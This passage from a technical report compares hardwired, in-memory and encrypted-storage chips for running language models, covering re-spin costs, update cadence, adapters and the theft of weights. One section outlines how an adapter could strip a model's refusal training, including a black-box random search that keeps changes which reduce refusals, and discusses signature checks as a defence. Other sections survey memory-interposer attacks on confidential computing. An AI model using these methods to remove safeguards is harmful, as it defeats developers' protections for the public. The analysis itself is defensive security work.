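### Why the wiring rules out training

In training, a computer measures the model's error and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. One step might change a weight from −0.0309 to −0.03091. If a chip stores this weight as −3 with a scaling factor of 0.0104, the nearest other values are −4 and −2, and moving to either would change the weight by about a thousand times as much as the step. GPUs avoid this problem by keeping the weights at higher precision during training, so that thousands of tiny changes can add up, but a hardwired chip cannot change its weights at all.

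Hardwired circuits also work in only one direction. Training has to pass an error backwards through the later layers to calculate how an early layer contributed to it, which means multiplying by each grid of weights with its rows and columns exchanged. None of the three hardwired designs has circuits for this.

An analog crossbar could do the reverse multiplication used in training if its designer put drivers and converters on both sides. But its cells still couldn't be set precisely enough for tiny updates, and a flash cell that survives 10,000 rewrites could wear out after 10,000 training steps. Developers would therefore train on GPUs for either kind of chip, though they can write the trained weights into a rewritable array without going back to a factory.

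### What a re-spin costs

Liu and colleagues estimate that the first run of their Hardwired-Neurons LPU would cost $184 million. Photomasks account for $64.6 million, and the rest pays for wafers, testing, packaging, licensed designs, tools and services. A re-spin, which revises the chip to hold new weights, would cost $44.3 million, including $36.9 million for masks. The foundry could make wafers in advance up to the seventh metal layer and finish them when new weights arrive.

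They give first-run estimates for other models too. Larger models cost less per weight, because their chips share most of the masks.

| Model | Weights | First run | Cost per billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | $38 million | $4.8 million |
| QwQ | 32 billion | $69 million | $2.2 million |
| GPT-oss | 120 billion | $184 million | $1.5 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | $353 million | $0.5 million |
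| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | $462 million | $0.5 million |

The estimate for the smallest model is close to what Taalas spent. Bajic says the company's first product, also an 8-billion-weight model, took 24 people and $30 million.

Taalas has not published the price of a re-spin. Liu and colleagues' figures imply about $230,000 for each of the 160 masks that change, so two new masks for an HC1 might cost around half a million dollars, or more if either layer needs several masks. Kharya told The Next Platform that training a model costs 100 times as much as getting a customised chip in reasonable volumes. That is plausible for the largest models. A $44.3 million re-spin would be 1% of the cost of a $4.4 billion training run, but 44% of the cost of a $100 million one.

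To see how many re-spins a developer could afford, Liu and colleagues' three-year totals are a useful starting point. They put a rack of eight hardwired systems at $186.2 million without updates and a cluster of 10,000 H100 GPUs at $530.4 million, including electricity. With n re-spins, the hardwired rack is cheaper as long as

$$186.2 + 44.3\,n < 530.4$$

which gives n < 7.8. Seven re-spins bring the total to $496.3 million, and an eighth takes it to $540.6 million. Counting the original, that makes eight models in 36 months, or one every four and a half months.

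This break-even assumes that every new model has the same number and size of layers. Liu and colleagues leave changes of shape to future work. If each replacement needed a full first run, the GPU budget would cover only one. The total also leaves out the GPUs a developer would need to serve a new model while the factory made its chips.

### A slow GPU in the comparison

The comparison depends heavily on GPU speed. Liu and colleagues say they tuned each system for its best throughput, but 45 tokens a second is low for an H100 even when it serves one user. GPT-oss 120B uses only about 5 billion of its weights for each token. Even if the GPU had to read 5 gigabytes per token, its memory could deliver that much data 670 times a second.

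A GPU can also serve many users together, reading the weights once for all of them. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, measured the effect on Nvidia's newer B300 with a 1.7-billion-weight model. Going from one user to sixteen raised the total from 445 to 2,346 tokens a second, although each user waited three times as long for a token. The same 5.3-fold gain would take Liu and colleagues' H100 to about 237 tokens a second, but this is only a rough guide because the GPU and the model are different.

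How much a faster GPU matters depends on how much text the developer needs to generate. The 10,000 GPUs produce 450,000 tokens a second at the speed Liu and colleagues report, while the hardwired rack could produce 2 million. The table is based on the assumption that a cluster's cost rises in proportion to its number of GPUs.

| Speed of one GPU | Re-spins that pay if demand is 450,000 tokens a second | Re-spins that pay if demand is 2 million |
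|---|---|---|
| 45 tokens a second | 7 | 49 |
| 90 | 1 | 22 |
| 237 | GPUs are cheaper from the start | 5 |
| 569 | GPUs are cheaper from the start | None; the first run only breaks even |

The hardwired rack therefore makes financial sense only for a developer with enormous demand for one model. Two million tokens a second is about 170 billion a day. GPU owners can also switch their chips to a different model if demand falls, an advantage the table does not count.

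### How long models stay current

The Next Platform argues that the time between major releases is getting longer and that people are growing attached to the models they use. It cites the complaints when OpenAI moved its customers to GPT-5 in August 2025. On this view, a large order of chips for one model could make sense.

Recent release dates do not support the first half of the argument. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August, Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, on average less than three months apart. SemiAnalysis soon wrote about Opus 4.7 and the coming release of Mythos. OpenAI released GPT-5 a little over five months after GPT-4.5, and GPT-5.1 three months after that.

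A developer that hardwired every Opus model at this pace would need about 12 re-spins in three years, well above the seven at break-even. If a new model came out every 2.8 months and Taalas took two months to make a chip for it, that chip would carry the newest model for about three and a half weeks.

Futurum notes that the two-month figure comes from the company and still needs validation in production. Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, notes that the HC1's model dated from July 2024, 19 months before the chip was announced, and presumes that the lead time is long. However, Taalas had to develop the whole platform for its first chip, so a second model on the same platform would be a fairer test.

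A hardwired chip can remain useful after a newer model is released, as long as the older model stays in service. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Opus in January 2026, 22 months after its release. If making a chip had taken the first two months, it could have run the model for the other 20. But OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its API in July 2025, less than five months after releasing it.

Some customers also accept an older model if it is faster. SemiAnalysis describes choosing speed over the most capable model for the first time, and paying a large premium for it. That supports the case for fast chips in general, including programmable ones.

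### Updating a model with an adapter

An adapter is the only way to change an HC1's behaviour from inside without making a new chip, and its size limits what it can do. A rank-16 adapter can alter a grid with 4,096 inputs and outputs in only 16 independent directions. That is often enough to teach a model a style, a format or a narrow task. NVIDIA describes even a rank of eight as very effective for many tasks, while higher ranks come closer to retraining the whole model.

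An adapter can adjust a hardwired model but cannot turn it into the next version of the model, because the chip has too little memory for a large adapter. On Llama 3.1 8B, a rank-16 adapter for every weight matrix in every layer would have about 42 million weights. At 16 bits each, they would fill 84 megabytes of SRAM, as much as the keys and values of 640 tokens. A rank-256 adapter would need 1.3 gigabytes, more than the HC1 could hold even if all its spare transistors were memory.

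Developers would train the adapter on a GPU. NVIDIA describes QLoRA, a method that passes the error backwards through a frozen 4-bit model and changes only the adapter. This suits a hardwired model, whose weights are also frozen and compressed, and the adapter could recover some of the accuracy lost in compression. But the GPU needs a software copy of the weights. A customer who wanted to adapt a secret model would have to obtain that copy or send training data to the developer.

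### Using an adapter to remove safeguards

Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and someone who can load an adapter may be able to undo that training. The blog post *AI baked into silicon* raises this possibility for Taalas's chip but does not test it with an experiment. It judges the attack harder than retraining an openly available model but possible for someone with resources, and warns that a working method would spread.

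The attack looks easier on the HC1, at least if the chip accepts any adapter. The HC1's base model is public, so an attacker can train an adapter on an ordinary computer and then load it onto the chip. *An Edge-First Generalized LLM LoRA Fine-Tuning Framework for Heterogeneous GPUs* describes software for training adapters on consumer hardware, including phones.

A secret model would be harder to adapt, because the attacker could not calculate how each change to the adapter affects the output. They could still make random changes, run the chip, and keep the changes that reduce refusals. A fast chip would speed up this search, but it is unclear whether the search would work with millions of adapter weights.

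The chip could reject any adapter that lacks the developer's digital signature. Hardwiring suits this check because the key for verifying signatures does not have to be secret, so the manufacturer can build it into the metal. The drawback is that customers would need the developer's approval for every adapter they trained on their own data.

Signatures alone are not enough if the safeguard is in the adapter. The chip calculates Wx + B(Ax), so setting B to zero restores the original model, including any flaw the adapter was meant to correct. To prevent this, the chip would have to run only with an adapter and reject old ones that the developer signed before discovering the flaw. A chip with no network connection cannot detect that a newer adapter exists.

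### Flaws that nobody can patch

If a model on a GPU turns out to have a serious flaw, its developer can restore an earlier version within minutes and load corrected weights later. Taalas estimates that corrected weights take at least two months with hardwired chips. *AI baked into silicon* compares such chips to openly released models, because the manufacturer cannot log how people use them, withdraw access or send an update.

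This comparison applies to chips that customers own. A company that keeps the chips in its own data centre can still log requests, put a filter in front of the model or switch the chips off. It can then move its users to GPUs if it has kept enough GPUs free. Liu and colleagues also leave the cost of these spare GPUs out of their three-year totals.

Filters work best against flaws that are easy to recognise from a request or an answer. They are less useful if the model makes subtle errors or behaves differently in a situation nobody has tested. An adapter may suppress dangerous knowledge, but the knowledge stays in the wiring.

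The start-up key suggested earlier for unscrambling each layer's inputs would also let the developer disable a chip after selling it. If the developer stopped sending the key, the chip would produce nonsense after its next restart. Customers would therefore need the developer's permission to run the model, and they may have bought the chip to avoid that.

Physical chips do have one safety advantage over a released file, which is that they can't be copied as easily as a file can be downloaded. Someone who finds a way to misuse a chip still needs another chip for each additional copy. *AI baked into silicon* concludes that developers need to test a model thoroughly before making millions of chips, but acknowledges that current safety tests are far from comprehensive.

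### Which models suit a permanent chip

Fixed weights are least of a problem for customers who want a model to stay the same. A hospital or bank that has spent months checking a model's behaviour may prefer a version with years of support to a better one that needs checking again. *AI baked into silicon* suggests that Taalas's chips could suit such a version, but that Anthropic is unlikely to offer one while AI is improving so quickly.

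Consumer devices are another possible use. Li proposes cartridges that each contain one model, like those of old game consoles, so that users could upgrade by swapping them. Li projects a cost of $52 for a 1.1-billion-weight model and $165 for a 7-billion-weight one, at volumes above 100,000. Both figures depend on the doubtful estimate of chip area discussed earlier. *AI baked into silicon* adds that a device maker may welcome a model that becomes outdated, since it gives customers a reason to buy the next device. The HC1 draws too much power for a phone or glasses, so this use would need a different chip.

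Small models that do one job many times a day look like good candidates for permanent wiring, but some of those jobs change. Manohararajah and Thangarasa, who work for the chip company Exstill, describe small models that screen prompts for safety, choose an agent's next action or draft text for a larger model. A safety filter needs updates when attackers find new tricks, so it is a poor candidate.

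A drafting model is safer to hardwire. It proposes several tokens, and the larger model checks them and replaces the first one it rejects. The larger model determines the final text, so an outdated drafter only slows generation. However, Manohararajah and Thangarasa trained a separate drafter for each of five larger models, which suggests that a hardwired drafter would lose much of its value when its larger model was retired.

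The owner of a hardwired model also has to accept the quality it had at manufacture. To find out how much compression reduced the quality of the HC1's model, Manohararajah and Thangarasa compared the chip's public service with 35 compressed versions of Llama 3.1 8B. They estimate that the HC1's version needs 14.6% more bits than the 16-bit original to encode the same text, which would put it at about the level of an ordinary 1.7-billion-weight model. If they are right, Taalas lost most of the benefit of the larger model. However, they are competitors of Taalas, and they could not measure the difference directly because the service does not return probabilities.

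Export is the one use where inflexibility is part of the appeal. *AI baked into silicon* gives the hypothetical example of a country buying a million chips with a model suited to its language and culture. The buyer could run public services without depending on a foreign company, and the seller would know that nobody could load a military model onto the chips. But the seller could not correct the model later, and the buyer's government might have laboratories that could read the weights from the chips.

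The case for hardwiring is weak for frontier services because new models are released too quickly and programmable chips are catching up in speed. OpenAI says it took its Jalapeño chip to tape-out, the point at which the finished design goes to the factory, in nine months. That is much longer than Taalas's two months, but OpenAI can load each new model onto the same chip. SemiAnalysis saw it generate about 1,400 tokens a second for one user on a GPT-oss model. The Hardwired-Neurons LPU would generate about 1,160 tokens a second per conversation on GPT-oss 120B, though it could do so for up to 216 conversations at once.

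Unreleased models are the least suitable for hardwiring, even though thieves may want them most. Researchers are still training them, comparing checkpoints and examining their weights, and a chip with fixed weights and no export path would prevent most of this work. Making the chip would also give outside companies a model that only the developer had held. Hardwiring makes sense only after the developer has finished a model and decided to deploy it for a long time.

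### Hardwiring part of the model

A designer could hardwire most of a model and keep the rest changeable. Li's hybrid does this by storing 30 to 40% of the weights in SRAM. For an 8-billion-weight model at 4 bits per weight, 30% is 9.6 billion bits. Holding them in SRAM at six transistors per bit would take about 58 billion transistors, more than the entire HC1 has.

Keeping the changeable part of the model on a neighbouring GPU avoids this problem. AMD plans to combine Taalas's technology with its Instinct GPUs. Futurum suggests that AMD might build hardwired circuits into one section of a GPU, and does not assume that the HC1 line will continue in its current form. A developer could easily update the layers on the GPU, but the retrained layers would still have to work with the fixed ones.

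How much extra hardware changeable weights require depends on the technology. Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *Stateless Stochastic Computing for Generative AI on Superconducting Logic*, estimate that their small image generator would need 6.8 to 11 times as much logic if its weights were programmable instead of hardwired. Their chip uses superconducting circuits, in which memory takes an unusually large amount of hardware, so the increase is probably near the upper end of the range across technologies.

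### Fixing the architecture and loading the weights

Exstill proposes a different compromise, a design that fixes the sequence of calculations and the size of every layer but keeps the weights in memory on the chip. Developers can load a new model if it has the same architecture. Manohararajah and Thangarasa argue that a chip built for one model is "obsolete the moment the model changes", whereas theirs needs only a new training run to take on a new task.

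Nobody has manufactured the chip, so its performance figures are estimates based on detailed circuit layouts. The smaller version would hold a 1.7-billion-weight model and generate 19,921 tokens a second for each of 12 users. Taalas reports 17,000 tokens a second for one user with a larger model. If Exstill's estimates are accurate, a chip does not need permanent weights to reach this speed with a small model.

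Exstill gives up some capacity. Its larger design would fit 4 billion weights on 746 square millimetres, while the HC1 fits 8 billion on 815, even though the HC1 uses an older manufacturing process. The comparison is not entirely fair to Exstill, because its chip would also have room for four conversations of 16,000 tokens, while the HC1's public service accepts no more than 6,144 tokens. An Exstill chip would still become outdated if developers moved to a different architecture, but its owner would not have to replace it for every new set of weights.

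Because the weights arrive as a file, the foundry never needs to see them. The developer could encrypt the file and have the chip decrypt it internally, with no command or test port that can send the weights back out. Manohararajah and Thangarasa do not describe such protection, but sealed inference does not require permanent weights.

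## Built-in weights and encrypted weights compared, attacker by attacker

Suppose a developer wants to protect a secret 8-billion-weight model and can afford a careful version of any of three designs. With encrypted storage, the developer releases the decryption key only to GPU servers that run in confidential mode and pass attestation. With hardwired weights, it orders a chip like Taalas's HC1, in one package with no way to export the weights. With an in-memory chip, it programs flash or other non-volatile cells in its own building, then disables the circuit that reads individual cells.

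Many real servers are less secure than this. Jain and colleagues say that confidential computing causes a slowdown of roughly 10 to 20% and that most inference runs without it. On an unprotected server, an attack called TunnelS can copy GPU memory from another machine with modified drivers while the PCIe link is idle.

### Attacks on confidential computing

Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly broken confidential computing with cheap interposers, small circuit boards that fit between a server's main memory modules and their sockets. The attacker has to open the server to install one, and typically also needs control of the server's operating system.

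With the memory encryption on Intel and AMD servers, writing the same data to the same address twice produces the same encrypted bits, which helps these attacks. *TEE Anchor* (2026) calls this a major root cause of two of the attacks, and notes that Intel's older technology for PCs resisted them by varying the encryption on every write. That older technology could encrypt only 512 megabytes, an eighth of a 4-gigabyte model. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that Intel gave up this protection to encrypt up to a terabyte.

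The cheapest interposer is the one KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built for their Battering RAM attack. It makes two memory addresses point to the same location, which gives the attacker access to protected data. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only observes memory traffic. *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* (Underhill, 2025) reports that WireTap extracted cryptographic keys from SGX, an Intel technology for isolating programs.

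Both attacks worked on DDR4, an older type of server memory. TEE.fail extended WireTap's approach to the newer DDR5 and to Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect whole virtual machines. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a DDR5 interposer that silently discards data on its way to memory, so the processor then reads old data as if it were new.

| Attack | Cost of equipment | Technologies affected | What the researchers obtained |
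|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Under €50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap, 2025 | Up to $1,000 | Intel SGX | Cryptographic keys |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Attestation keys and other signing keys |
| DDRop, 2026 | $159 in parts | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Plaintext memory of a virtual machine; forged attestation |

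The upper figure for WireTap comes from Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* (2025), which gives a range of $50 to $1,000 for the two DDR4 attacks. The $159 figure for DDRop excludes assembly and research. De Meulemeester and colleagues obtained plaintext from memory only in TDX's default mode. A stronger mode prevents this, but they could still forge the attestation of a virtual machine they controlled.

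None of these four attacks reads GPU memory. The interposers connect to the main processor's memory modules, whereas a GPU's high-bandwidth memory is inside the GPU's package. But a thief may be able to get the weights without reading GPU memory. Chuang and colleagues passed Nvidia's attestation check with a report from a different computer, while running their own programs without any protection. A developer who trusted that check would send the decryption key to the attacker. The weights also pass through the main processor's memory on their way to the GPU, where an attack like DDRop could copy them.

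*GPUBreach* (2026) read weights from GPU memory using Rowhammer, a technique that flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows. It used the copied weights to identify which family a model belonged to, and left rebuilding a working model for later. The attacker shared a GPU with the victim. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), one protected virtual machine has the whole GPU in a typical confidential deployment, so no other user shares it.

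Intel and AMD both say that physical attacks are out of scope for these products. Intel (2025) repeated this for TEE.fail, which affects its 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot fix the memory encryption in current processors with an update. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

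How much this matters depends on who has the server. A developer who runs a guarded data centre can keep most people away from the memory sockets, but a developer who rents servers relies on confidential computing to protect the weights from the people who run the building, and an interposer defeats that protection.

Some newer attacks need no physical access. *Mior* (2026) lets whoever controls the host software on an AMD server read and alter a protected virtual machine's memory. *SKYFALL* extracts data from protected machines through the processor's cache. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used only software to extract the root secret that AMD builds into its EPYC Milan processors. A related weakness affects the connection over which a server proves its identity. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026)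 reports that an attacker can divert that connection to a compromised machine without the user noticing. Researchers tested seven ways of tying the proof to the connection, and none prevented the diversion.

### Which arrangement is strongest

None of the three is strongest against every attacker.

| Attacker | Encrypted storage with confidential computing | Hardwired chip | In-memory chip | Strongest |
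|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote intruder | Take over the serving program or the host, then smuggle the weights out | Imitate the model or find another copy | The same, or exploit the update system | Hardwired |
| Data-centre insider | Install an interposer and control the host | Steal a chip and photograph it | Steal a chip and measure its cells | Hardwired or in-memory |
| Insider at the developer | Copy a checkpoint | Copy a checkpoint | Copy a checkpoint | None |
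| Holder of a chip | Trick the developer into releasing the key | Photograph the weight layers | Restore the read circuit or probe the cells | Encrypted storage |
| Manufacturer | Hide a circuit or vouch for a fake server | Copy the layout | Hide a circuit | Encrypted storage or in-memory |
| State | Tamper with a running server or recruit staff | Obtain a chip or the layout | Obtain a chip or recruit staff | Encrypted storage in a guarded building |

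**Remote intruder.** Confidential computing protects weights from other software on the server, but not from a flaw in the serving program itself, which has to handle the decrypted weights. An intruder who gets that far still has to send gigabytes out unnoticed. Brown and colleagues model this with a fixed chance p of detection each day, so that the chance of finishing a theft that takes T days is

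$$(1-p)^T$$

If p is 1%, a theft that takes 160 days succeeds 20% of the time. Compressing the model sixteenfold shortens the theft to 10 days and raises the chance of success to 90%. On a sealed hardwired chip, the intruder finds no weights to send. They can steal any adapter while the server is loading it and collect the model's answers, but neither gives them the model itself. An in-memory chip offers almost the same protection, although the developer must secure whatever system it uses to write new weights.

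**Insider.** A data-centre technician is best placed to install an interposer. De Meulemeester and colleagues say that one brief visit is enough, after which the attack runs entirely in software. To steal weights from a hardwired or in-memory chip, the technician would have to take the chip away, which the owner is more likely to notice, and then pay for laboratory work. An insider at the developer can copy a checkpoint without attacking the hardware at all. Hardwiring also gives insiders at the chip designer and the foundry a copy to steal.

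**Holder of a chip.** An ordinary GPU contains no weights once its power is off, so a thief gains nothing by buying a discarded one. Someone with a whole server could try to forge its attestation and request the decryption key. Chuang and colleagues describe defending against this by verifying that the server is in a trusted location or by sending keys only to approved processors. A hardwired chip always contains the model, and photographing the chip might cost several hundred thousand dollars. Charge in flash cells is harder to photograph than metal, but an attacker who restored the read circuit could read the weights without photography.

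**Manufacturer.** The foundry receives a hardwired model as part of the order. To steal weights from in-memory chips or encrypted storage, it would have to add a hidden circuit and wait for someone to load the weights. Encrypted storage also requires trust in the companies that vouch for the hardware. For example, AMD's attestation reports depend on certificates that lead back to AMD's root key, so AMD could in principle vouch for a fake server. A developer that programs in-memory chips in its own building does not need remote attestation to deliver the weights.

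**State.** A government can recruit a technician, seize equipment or order a company to give it access. Hardwiring makes theft easier because the government needs only one chip, from anywhere in the world, and can work on it unobserved. With encrypted storage, it has to reach a server while the server has the key, or persuade the developer to release the key to another machine. Guards can make this difficult, and the developer can shut the servers down if it suspects an attack. Neither hardwiring nor encryption stops a state that already has an agent with access to the original checkpoints.

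### Replacing a key and recalling a chip

With encrypted storage, the developer can often limit the damage if it discovers a leak in time. If a key leaks but the thief has no copy of the encrypted file, the developer can re-encrypt the model with a new key. If the thief has the file but not the key, destroying every copy of the key makes the stolen file useless. The developer has lost the model only if the thief has both, or has already copied the decrypted weights.

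Secrets inside processors are harder to replace. AMD calculates the attestation key for each firmware version by repeatedly hashing the root secret that Shen and Qin extracted. Hashing is impractical to reverse, so the key for an old version does not reveal the key for a newer one. But an attacker who has the root secret can calculate every key and claim to run any version, including future ones, so a firmware update cannot fix the problem. The developer can still stop sending decryption keys to Milan processors and run the model on other servers, because the weights are not permanently stored in the Milan processors.

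Nobody can withdraw a hardwired chip's weights in this way, as they stay in the metal after the chip is lost, sold or thrown away. If each of N chips has an independent chance q of going missing, the chance of losing at least one is

$$1-(1-q)^N$$

Even if only one chip in 100,000 goes missing, there is a 95% chance that at least one will go missing from an order of 300,000. A thief needs only a few chips, and may prefer to wait until reading the weights from them costs less.

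Physical attacks can become much cheaper than defenders expect. Chuang and colleagues cite a 2020 paper that put the cost of a memory interposition set-up at about $170,000, but they built theirs for less than $1,000. They consider the old figure a large overestimate, so falling prices don't fully explain the difference, and chip photography may not become cheaper in the same way. But the designer of a hardwired chip has to estimate what reading it will cost over the whole time its weights need to stay secret.

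Most commercial models may not need protection for long. If competitors release better models within a year, a copy that takes five years to extract has little commercial value. But a model with dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a weapon, could remain dangerous for decades.

Loading the weights from a file also makes it easier for developers to tell which copy of a model leaked. Brown and colleagues found that forensic watermarks, small changes to the weights that identify a stolen model, are cheap and reasonably robust. A developer could put a different watermark in each server's copy. Chips made from the same masks would all carry the same watermark, so the developer could not use it to tell which chip the thief had used.

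### Destroying old chips

To dispose of hardwired chips securely, the owner would need to track each one from the factory onwards, including those that failed testing, and physically destroy its weight layers. Cutting the chips up might not be enough. The HC1 holds nearly 10 million weights per square millimetre, so a fragment measuring 2 mm by 2 mm contains about 39 million. Because every chip has the same pattern, a thief could also fill gaps with fragments from other chips. Grinding the weight layers to dust or melting the chip would be safer. An independent witness could check the serial numbers to confirm that nobody had swapped any chips beforehand.

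The owner of an in-memory chip can erase it first, as long as the chip still works. Sealing makes the erasure harder to verify, because the owner can no longer read individual cells to confirm they are blank. Nonsense output from the model is weaker evidence, since some layers might still be intact. It would be better for the chip to erase every cell, test them internally and report only whether all passed. The owner would have to destroy any chip too damaged to do this.

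Retiring an encrypted model takes less physical work. The owner destroys the key and switches off the servers, which clears the decrypted weights from GPU memory. Old disks then contain only encrypted data, unless someone saved an unencrypted copy or a backup of the key.

### Scrambling weights before wiring them in

A developer could combine the two approaches by using the start-up key suggested earlier. The chip would need the key to unscramble each layer's inputs, so a photograph or layout of the chip would not be enough to run the model. Destroying the key would also disable lost chips, provided they do not store it permanently.

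The simplest method shuffles the order of the inputs to each grid of weights. A Beneš network, a standard arrangement of two-way switches, can put n inputs in any order. When n is a power of two, it uses

$$n \log_2 n - \frac{n}{2}$$

switches. For 4,096 inputs, that is 47,104. Llama 3.1 8B would need four networks in each of its 32 layers, three with 4,096 inputs and a larger one with 14,336. Together they would have about 11.6 million switches. At roughly 100 transistors per switch for 8-bit inputs, this would add about 1.2 billion transistors, or 2% of the HC1's total. Each token would pass through 3,072 stages of switches. Even if each stage took a nanosecond, this would add about three microseconds to the 59 that the HC1 takes per token, or 5%. The wiring between the switches might take up more space than the switches themselves, so these figures are probably low.

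Shuffling adds little overhead, but it may not be secure. Each network needs its own order. If the developer used one order throughout the model, the shuffled model would give exactly the same answers as the original, and a thief could run it without the key. Even with separate orders, a thief would not have to try all of the more than 10<sup>13,000</sup> ways to arrange 4,096 inputs. Some inputs have unusually large weights in many layers, which might help the thief match them. Unlike a cipher key with a few wrong bits, a partly correct order might also give a partly working model, which the thief could improve step by step.

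Encrypting the value of every weight would be more secure, but would use much more circuitry. At the earlier estimate of 68,000 weights per tick and four bits per weight, the HC1 would need 272,000 fresh bits of key material per tick. A fast circuit for AES, a standard cipher, can produce 128 bits per tick, so the chip would need about 2,100 such circuits, along with circuits to decrypt each weight before use. The added circuitry would be an even bigger problem for a Metal-Embedding chip. It would have to be able to send each input to any of 16 regions, which would require a switch for every weight in place of the fixed wire that makes the design compact.

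In-memory chips have a similar problem, and *YAVIN* (2026) describes designs that address it by adding trusted circuits to the memory. A developer can also scramble the weights differently on each chip and change the order when it rewrites the cells.

With hardwired chips, the model's security now depends on the key. If the chip stores the key permanently, a thief may be able to extract it. AMD blocked software from reading the fuses that held the Milan root secret, but Shen and Qin found that it had not properly blocked software from writing to them, and used this flaw to recover the secret. A key sent at start-up and kept in on-chip SRAM is safer because it never has to leave the package for a memory module, where an interposer could observe it. Tamper-resistant hardware could add protection. In November 2026, AMD announced a line of chips designed to withstand sophisticated physical attacks,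 according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*.

Security therefore depends on the key again, but a stolen key is now harder to deal with. A key extracted from one chip works for every chip made from the same masks, and the developer cannot change it without revising the masks and manufacturing new chips.

### Comparison with RAND's security levels

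RAND's security levels describe a whole system, so no chip has a level by itself. The levels are still useful for judging which attackers each arrangement might help to stop.

RAND includes confidential computing among its measures for SL4, the level meant to stop leading state-sponsored groups. The equipment for the TEE.fail attack costs no more than the $1,000 RAND budgets for an amateur. The attack also requires access to the data centre and control of the server's operating system, which an amateur would not normally have but an insider might. Confidential computing can therefore contribute to SL4 only if the data centre's guards and procedures keep attackers away from the hardware and the developer avoids processors with known software flaws.

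A hardwired chip on public sale might reach SL2. Reading its weights would cost far more than the $10,000 available to a professional opportunist, but the estimated cost of several hundred thousand dollars is within a crime syndicate's $1 million budget. The actual cost could be higher, since nobody has demonstrated the process on a chip like the HC1. Keeping the chips in a guarded data centre would make them harder to obtain, but the designer and foundry would still have copies of the weights, which conflicts with RAND's advice to keep few central copies at SL3 and above.

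In-memory chips fit RAND's higher security levels better than hardwired chips do because their manufacturer never receives the weights. In a guarded building, they could offer an alternative to confidential computing for SL4. They also come closest to the sealed device that RAND proposed for SL5, but they would still need its tamperproof enclosure and a secure way to load the weights. This assessment is tentative because no in-memory chip yet runs a large language model and nobody has tested such a chip against a well-funded attacker.

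No government agency, standards body or security laboratory appears to have published an assessment of built-in weights as a security measure. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a list of security controls, recommends protecting stored weights with encryption, including hardware-based encryption, and restricted access, but does not mention building them into chips. It also advises keeping weights on secure servers instead of local devices, which is an argument against selling secret models in consumer hardware.

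The HC1 would be a good chip to test. A laboratory could open one, try to read its weights and compare the results with Taalas's compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B. This would give the first measured cost and error rate for reading a hardwired language model, without putting a secret model at risk.
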